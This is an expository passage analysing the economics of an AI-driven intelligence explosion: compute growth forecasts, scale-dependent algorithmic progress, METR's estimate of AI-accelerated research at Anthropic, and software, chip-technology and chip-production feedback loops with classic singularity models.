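Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. They report that the computing power used for individual training runs has grown faster, 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, though they know of few figures for models since 2024. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar figure of 4.5-fold, but with a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold for 2022 to 2024.

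Training runs can't outgrow the chip stock forever. At growth rates of 4.5-fold a year for training compute and 3.3-fold for the chip stock, the share of the chips that one run occupies rises by 36% a year. OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, so a company in that position could sustain this rise for about seven years before a single run needed all of its research compute.

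Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that growth in the chip stock would soon slow. Investors want to see returns before they pay for the next expansion, and each expansion takes longer to build than the last. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a large data centre takes one to three years, and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. OpenAI then owned more than $15 billion of computing hardware, and its value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the delays to push this to about 2035.

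That means spending would grow about 1.5-fold a year on average. Computing power would grow faster, since chips keep getting better for the price. Epoch AI acknowledged that the delays it used might be too long, because xAI had built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. It also thought that training runs could keep growing 5-fold a year for another year or two if companies diverted chips from other uses.

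A slowdown in hardware growth reduces software growth more when r is closer to 1. If hardware growth fell from 3.3-fold to 2-fold a year, steady software growth would also fall from 3.3-fold to 2-fold a year for r = 0.5, but from 119-fold to 16-fold a year for r = 0.8.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizon. The horizon and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In a model where investment in compute also drives progress in algorithms, this implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so the horizon grows more slowly when compute does. Their model assumes that a software-only singularity does not happen, so its forecasts are not evidence against one.

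### Improvements that work only at scale

All of these formulas multiply S by H, which is valid only if an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a small training run also halves it for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions were responsible.

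They first trained small models with and without various inventions of the period, such as new optimizers and new ways of encoding word order, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes brought less than a twofold gain. The largest gain came from switching from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, to Transformers, the design behind almost all current language models. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested added less than another factor of ten, which left the total below 100, far short of 22,000.

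They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the gap between them grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the scale of 2023 gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing computation between larger models and more text contributes another factor of 3.7, and its benefit also grows with scale. All other improvements together contribute a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total gain of about 3,360-fold, of which the Transformer and the new rule account for 88% on a logarithmic scale.

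At small scales, algorithms improved much more slowly than people had thought. For a training run of 10¹⁶ calculations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain from better algorithms might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

The figure of 352 relies on a large extrapolation. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted begin at 10¹⁶ calculations, and a 2023 training run used about a million times more. Hardly anyone has studied how to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. However, when they made the difference between the two trends 25% larger or smaller, the new network and the new rule still accounted for most of the gain.

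### Why this breaks the product

If a new algorithm's advantage over the old one grows as C^a, where C is the amount of computation, then C calculations with the new algorithm are worth C^(1+a) with the old one. Doubling the hardware therefore more than doubles effective compute, and no single number S describes the software on every machine.

Gundlach and colleagues show how this affects measurements of progress. They imagine a series of Transformer models, all built to the same design, with training runs that grow about fourfold a year. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as a simpler Transformer, so by that comparison there is no progress. The 63% corresponds to an a of about 0.35, at which every tenfold increase in hardware multiplies the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs by 2.2. Putting the 63% into the formula for r would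 give positive returns to research, even though the research had discovered nothing and the yearly gain would be zero on fixed hardware.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version that replaces the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T with min(A, T) × T. Better algorithms then help only until A catches up with T. On fixed hardware, capability could never exceed T², however high the returns to research were. If hardware grew steadily, capability's long-run growth rate could be at most twice that of hardware.

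Scale-dependent improvements are also harder to find, because a new algorithm may look useless in a small test and help only in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow discovery as well. But fixed hardware can be large, and a company with a million chips could still look for every improvement that works at that scale. It would miss those that need ten million chips, and the improvements it had already found would stop growing in value.

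### How much of r depends on growing hardware?

Scale-dependent gains make estimates of r too high, but Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the error is probably small. An estimate that compares today's algorithms with those of 2012 includes the effect of all the hardware growth since then, while one that compares them with last year's includes the effect of only one year's growth. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months.

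He illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ calculations in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ calculations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. To find the gain on fixed hardware, the company would use the 2026 algorithms to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ calculations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

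Going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers r by about a quarter. This is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it would turn an estimate of 1.2 into 0.9. Davidson wants companies to publish the figures needed to make this correction.

Some public evidence is available on progress at a fixed scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and training datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ calculations per training run, newer text made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling every year. Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is not a fair measure for models trained on different text.

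Software can evidently improve a good deal without larger training runs. But the researchers who created the newer designs and text collections had more hardware every year. Fixing the size of the final run therefore removes the direct effect of hardware growth on the result, but not its effect on the research.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The strongest evidence so far that AI speeds up its own development also comes from a company whose hardware was growing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on interviews with about 15 employees and an eleven-week study of internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the evaluators. Growth on Anthropic's version of the Epoch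 Capabilities Index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute, which is different from holding hardware fixed. On hardware that triples every year, progress can accelerate for a while even if r is below 1. If λ is 0.6 and software starts out doubling every year, then after one year software progress is 1.7 times as fast as at the start for r = 0.8, and 2.1 times as fast for r = 1.2. Both figures fall inside METR's interval. The comparison is loose, because the index also reflects training compute and people still do much of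 the research at Anthropic. But it suggests that we should expect a doubled pace whether r is above or below 1.

Hardware may also have contributed more than METR's 80% implies. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and research compute had grown by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the speed-up. He concludes that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

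A LessWrong writer offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled similarly in late 2025, and the writer suggests that this may be the same one-off change, arriving later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates a 90% acceleration at the frontier to April 2024, before AI agents could have contributed much. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the late-2025 speed-up, so its 80% applies to the more recent part.

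In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards. More labour appears to have doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute. Davidson thinks this rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but that a shortage could still appear at three or ten times the pace. He says the findings leave open how much progress depends on scale, though he takes METR's failure to find any bottleneck ahead as some evidence against heavy dependence.

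Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes the company has already crossed it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. As Cotra describes the policy, progress must be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Compute can still grow at its ordinary pace, so a company could cross the threshold with an r well below 1.

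### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

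*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in effective compute brings ever smaller reductions in loss, so effective compute must have grown much faster than before.

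It is harder to say how much faster. Scaling laws treat loss as the sum of a floor, which no model can get below, and a part that shrinks as a power of compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for small Transformers. If that exponent applied here, lowering the loss from 0.80 to 0.76 would take 1.7 times the effective compute with no floor, 4.7 times with a floor of 0.5, and 11 times with a floor of 0.6.

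A loss curve also does not show whether the extra effective compute came from software or hardware. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong writer argues that public information explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model from around March 2026 then combined two years of research, and over the following months the company caught up by doing several larger training runs on hardware it already had. On this account, the fall in loss reflects a backlog of human research and a sudden increase in the hardware used for pretraining. The writer calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" but does not claim to know that it is right.

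Pretraining loss also measures only part of the software. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki and noted that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. If AI researchers improved mainly that stage, a self-improvement loop could run for some time without lowering the loss.

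## Hardware that AI helps to improve and build

AI can also speed up the growth of its own hardware. It can design better chips, help build and run the factories that make them, or earn money to buy them. Software research that would slow to a stop on fixed hardware may then continue, because each gain in intelligence brings more computing power as well as better programs. But making chips takes much longer than changing a program, so this kind of growth starts slowly.

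### Two weak loops that add up

Suppose that a 1% gain in intelligence produces 0.6% more software in the next round. On fixed hardware, each gain is 60% of the last, and the gains soon fade. If software is fixed instead and a 1% gain in intelligence produces 0.5% more hardware, each gain is half the last, and the gains fade even faster. If AI improves both, a 1% gain in intelligence leads to a further gain of 0.6% + 0.5% = 1.1%, and the gains grow from round to round.

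The table gives the gain in intelligence in each round, in per cent.

| What AI improves | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Sum of all gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.10 | 25 |
| Hardware only | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Both | 10 | 11 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 23.6 | no limit |

In the last row, better chips help the AI write software, and better software helps it design chips, though neither loop is stronger than it is on its own. Someone who measured only the software loop could correctly rule out an intelligence explosion from software alone and still miss one from software and hardware together.

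The hardware loop can also work through the economy. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI raises output, which pays for more computing power. For example, if 1% more capability raised AI companies' income by 2%, and 1% more income raised their computing power by 0.25%, the loop's strength would be 2 × 0.25, or 0.5. The strengths of separate loops add up, as in the table.

### Machines that pay for more machines

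Reinvestment can produce a singularity even if research brings very little. Suppose machines do all the work, including the work of building more machines. Let K be the number of machines and A the yearly output of each one, which depends on technology. If the owners reinvest a share s of the output, then

dK/dt = s × A × K

With constant technology, this is ordinary exponential growth. If s × A is 10% a year, the machines double about every seven years.

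Now let the rest of the output pay for research, and let technology be a power of all the research done so far, A = R^ε. The exponent ε can be small. If it is 0.1, doubling all past research makes each machine only 7% more productive. Since machines and research each receive a fixed share of the same output, R and K eventually grow in proportion, so K can stand in for R:

dK/dt = g₀ × K^(1+ε)

Here K starts at 1 and g₀ is the initial growth rate. The exponent is above 1 for any positive ε, so K always reaches a singularity at time 1/(ε × g₀). With an initial growth rate of 10%, it comes after 20 years for ε = 0.5 and after 100 years for ε = 0.1. On a fixed stock of machines, the same research with ε = 0.5 would produce only linear growth.

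When ε is small, growth accelerates too slowly for most people to call it an explosion. For ε = 0.1, the growth rate takes 50 years to rise from 10% to 20% a year.

The result also depends on machines replacing workers completely. If the economy still needs a fixed number of people, so that output rises only with K^0.4, the exponent on K becomes 0.4 + ε, and a singularity requires an ε above 0.6. A fixed supply of land or energy weakens the result in the same way. In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it.

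### Chips that speed up their own designers

Some of the oldest mathematical models of an intelligence explosion concern chips. In Ord's simplified account of one, computing speed takes two years to double at first. The researchers are AI programs that run on the new chips, so they then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years.

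Yudkowsky made the same calculation on a mailing list in 1996. Hanson had suggested that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that ever-faster chips would overcome any such difficulty. Faster chips would not overcome it if each doubling of chip speed needed more than twice as much thinking as the last.

Ord attributes the model to Ray Solomonoff, but the original was more elaborate and included money. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, and

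dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

The first equation describes how many artificial researchers are bought with a yearly budget R. At R = 1 and the starting price, a year's spending buys as many artificial researchers as there are human ones. In the second equation, the price of computing halves every four years while the community is at its original size, and every two years once the community has doubled. Solomonoff calculated that c would become infinite after 4.6 years for R = 1, 11.1 years for R = 0.1 and 21.5 years for R = 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time to the singularity less than five times as long, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper in the meantime.

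Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would be a thousand times cheaper in 40 years. He estimated that matching the whole community would take ten thousand such machines, which would then cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from that point would bring the singularity about 11 years later. He thought infinite growth was "a bit high" and expected growth of at least 100-fold. He considered the steady fall in prices the critical assumption, since it had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

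The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest assumption that would still give a singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he assumed that computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. If that power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if the power of each computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge, total power rises with the square of knowledge, and there is a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec found that any exponent above 1 is enough, though the singularity may be far away. It comes after 10 units of time with an exponent of 1.1, and after 100 with an exponent of 1.01.

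A version with separate generations of chips gives a similar result. If the first generation takes two years and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, which adds up to 3.3 years. Speed rises by 300%, then 125%, then 78%, so the percentage gains keep shrinking until the singularity. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the generations take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the sum is infinite.

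In a 1999 mailing-list discussion of Moravec's equations, Hal Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns diminish and coordinating more computers wastes effort. Someone replied that the more serious problem was that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

### Using chips and running on them

Chip engineers already use computers in their work, but *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) suggests that this feedback loop is weak. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, the next doubling would take 17 months instead of 18, and that if they had to use ten-year-old computers, it would take 19. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such old machines. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many of them together, at a small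 cost for the company.

He then supposed that the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed. Chips six doublings ahead of their own would make them work 64 times as fast. If each doubling takes 18 months of the engineers' own time, the first takes 18 calendar months, the next 9, and the next 4.5, and the series ends after three years. At 64 times human speed, a halt in chip progress that lasted ten years for the engineers would last only eight weeks for outsiders.

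Yudkowsky did not offer this model as a forecast. In a 1998 message, he had called an earlier version an illustration of positive feedback, because nothing justified assuming that the 18-month doublings would continue forever. He also thought that it missed the most interesting possibility, smarter researchers instead of faster ones. Hanson called the 2008 model "extremely stark" and said it left out the usual parts of even simple growth models.

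The thought experiment assumes that the whole economy runs on the faster chips, including robots with equally fast hands and sensors. Real factories would not speed up just because the engineers did. Suppose that 12 of the 18 months are thinking, which takes half as long after each doubling, and the other 6 are physical work, which always takes the same time. Successive doublings then take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, approaching a minimum of 6. Because of this minimum, Ord's condition on generation times rules out a singularity, and chips end up improving about fourfold a year.

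### Three loops

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill divide the physical steps into two loops, chip technology and chip production, alongside a software loop. They estimate the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war. They call these estimates very rough.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth in effective compute |
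|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and manufacturers | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Mining, transport, and building and running factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

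Each doubling of hardware research has brought roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, and the estimate for chip technology relies on this record. Forethought expects lower returns in future because AI would supply only the thinking, not the laboratories, and because chips are now closer to their physical limits. Returns could fall a long way before a doubling of effort brought less than one doubling of performance.

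The production loop needs hardly any new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. If the robots also improve their own design, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could reduce the returns, but in the past innovation has more than made up for such shortages.

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and at about 90% for all three loops. If the strengths of the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough by itself would be 82.5% for the first two and 96.5% for all three. Loops too weak separately could also succeed together, raising the chance further. Forethought's lower figures therefore make sense only if weak loops tend to occur together, as they might if ideas ran out in all these areas at once.

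### A condition for the whole economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

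To see how such a condition works in a simplified case, suppose the supply of AI labour rises by 1% and AI does a share *a* of the tasks in each sector.

- In software research, effort rises by a%, so software eventually improves by r × a%.
- In chip research, chips eventually improve by r_H × a%, where r_H is the return to hardware research.
- In the rest of the economy, output rises by a% once companies have expanded their buildings and equipment to match. The extra income buys a% more chips.

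The supply of AI labour is the product of software, chip quality and the number of chips, so the three percentages add up. Growth accelerates if

(r + r_H + 1) × a > 1

With r = 1.2 for software and r_H = 5 for chips, the bracket is 7.2, so AI has to do about 14% of the tasks in every sector. Davidson and colleagues report 13% from the full model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their paper. They explain that returns have diminished much less severely in chip research than in other sectors, so automating a task in chip research raises growth far more than automating one in ordinary production.

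Growth also rises steeply before automation reaches the threshold. In the full model, automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate of output, and automating 13% makes growth explosive.

In their simulation, AI does all of the software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity comes within six years. In the simplified version, chip research and ordinary production then contribute 5 × 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.3, of the required 1, so the software loop needs only an r above 0.7.

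Hardware feedback matters even more if research needs chips for experiments. If those chips have a weight of two thirds, r has to be above 3 for an explosion on fixed hardware. But if AI adds to hardware as in the simulation, hardware grows by 0.43% for every 1% of software growth. Because the new chips can run both experiments and AI researchers, research input grows by 0.43% from the chips and 0.33% from the better software, so r only has to be above 1/0.76, or about 1.3. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 lie on both sides of this value.

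The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation leave out the bottleneck from tasks that only people can do. Davidson and colleagues think these bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity, and that physical limits on building computing power will affect how fast everything happens.

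### The years between an order and a working chip

The table gives the estimates behind Epoch AI's 2025 forecast that growth in the chip stock would soon slow.

| Size of the investment | Main obstacle | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
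| About $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Much of the wait comes from the supply chain. Upgrading a chip factory requires new machines, largely from the Dutch company ASML, which take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Engineers then have to install them and get them to produce enough working chips. Getting permits to build a new factory in the United States can take years. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expected less delay under the current government.

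These waits matter more for some hardware improvements than for others. According to Forethought, a factory can often start printing a new chip design without delay. A better chip-printing machine helps only after someone has built it and installed it in a factory, and a discovery in materials science can take much longer to have an effect. The first hardware gains from AI would therefore probably come from chip design.

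A production loop with four-year rounds would at first expand the chip stock much more slowly than it is growing now. If each generation of factories earned enough to build twice as many, output would grow by 19% a year. For new factories alone to sustain the current growth of 3.3-fold a year, each generation would have to be more than 100 times the size of the last. Much of today's growth must therefore come from better chips and from factories that switch to making AI chips, and eventually no factories will be left to switch.

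Cost is a further obstacle. xAI spent nearly $10 billion on hardware for the second phase of its Colossus data centre, so a thousandfold expansion at the same prices would cost about $10 trillion. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Cheaper chips would lower the cost, and high revenue from the AI could cover more of it, but investors would still have to commit funds years before they saw any return.

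Epoch AI acknowledged that robots could speed up construction and that AI could improve the design of projects, but called this very speculative. Companies can also shorten the wait without AI, for example by applying for permits before they have the money. Overall, Epoch AI expected that such measures would not prevent a slowdown.

Forethought finds very short rounds more plausible in the long run. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and each new fly has a new brain, so biology can copy computing hardware that fast. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and factories for general-purpose chips might take longer to double. Forethought thinks effective compute could conceivably double every day eventually, about 100 times as fast as in recent years.

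### Energy and the limits of chips

Hardware growth also has limits. Forethought estimates that the current kind of chip could become about 100 times better, and that chips close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, could be a million times better. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth, and by another factor of a billion if solar panels in space captured all of the sun's output.

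Better chips and more of them could increase computing power by a factor of about 100 billion without energy from space. At today's growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, this increase would take 21 years. Either a hardware explosion or steady growth sustained for that long could therefore reach the ceiling well within a lifetime. If factories instead doubled only every four years, the 100,000-fold growth in production alone would take 66 years.

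### Why the likeliest explosion is the slowest

The production loop has the best chance of accelerating because it can repeat what already works. A second factory can copy the first without any new discovery, but mining, transporting and assembling the materials for each copy takes years. Copying better software takes almost no time, but the next improvement requires a new idea, and new ideas get harder to find. Improving chip technology requires both new ideas and new physical equipment.

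The round model shows what happens when a fast loop and a slow one run together. Suppose again that a 1% gain in intelligence yields 0.6% more software and 0.5% more hardware, but that the software arrives after three months and the hardware after three years.

The first gain of 10% leads to software gains of 6%, 3.6%, 2.2% and so on. By the end of the third year, these gains have shrunk to 0.04% a round. Then the first new chips arrive, and the gain rises back to 5%. These chips set off a second wave of software improvements, which leads to more chips three years later.

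Each wave is larger than the last. Every 1% of new hardware raises intelligence by a total of 1%/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5%, before the software improvements fade. That gain then produces 0.5 × 2.5%, or 1.25%, more hardware. The gains total 25% in the first wave, about 31% in the second and about 39% in the third.

A fixed delay therefore slows growth but does not change the threshold, since the gains still grow in the long run whenever the two effects add up to more than 1%. The gain per round would double every 22 months if chips arrived as quickly as software, but with the three-year wait it takes more than ten years to double.

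Forethought describes three scenarios it finds fairly plausible, one of which resembles these waves. In its "bumpy" scenario, software improves rapidly by about three factors of ten and then slows, and a hardware explosion follows later, starting slowly. In the "gradual" scenario, progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and does not accelerate until AI and robots have also taken over chip production. The "rapid" scenario begins with a software explosion of at least six factors of ten. The resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips, so hardware growth takes over before software has noticeably slowed.
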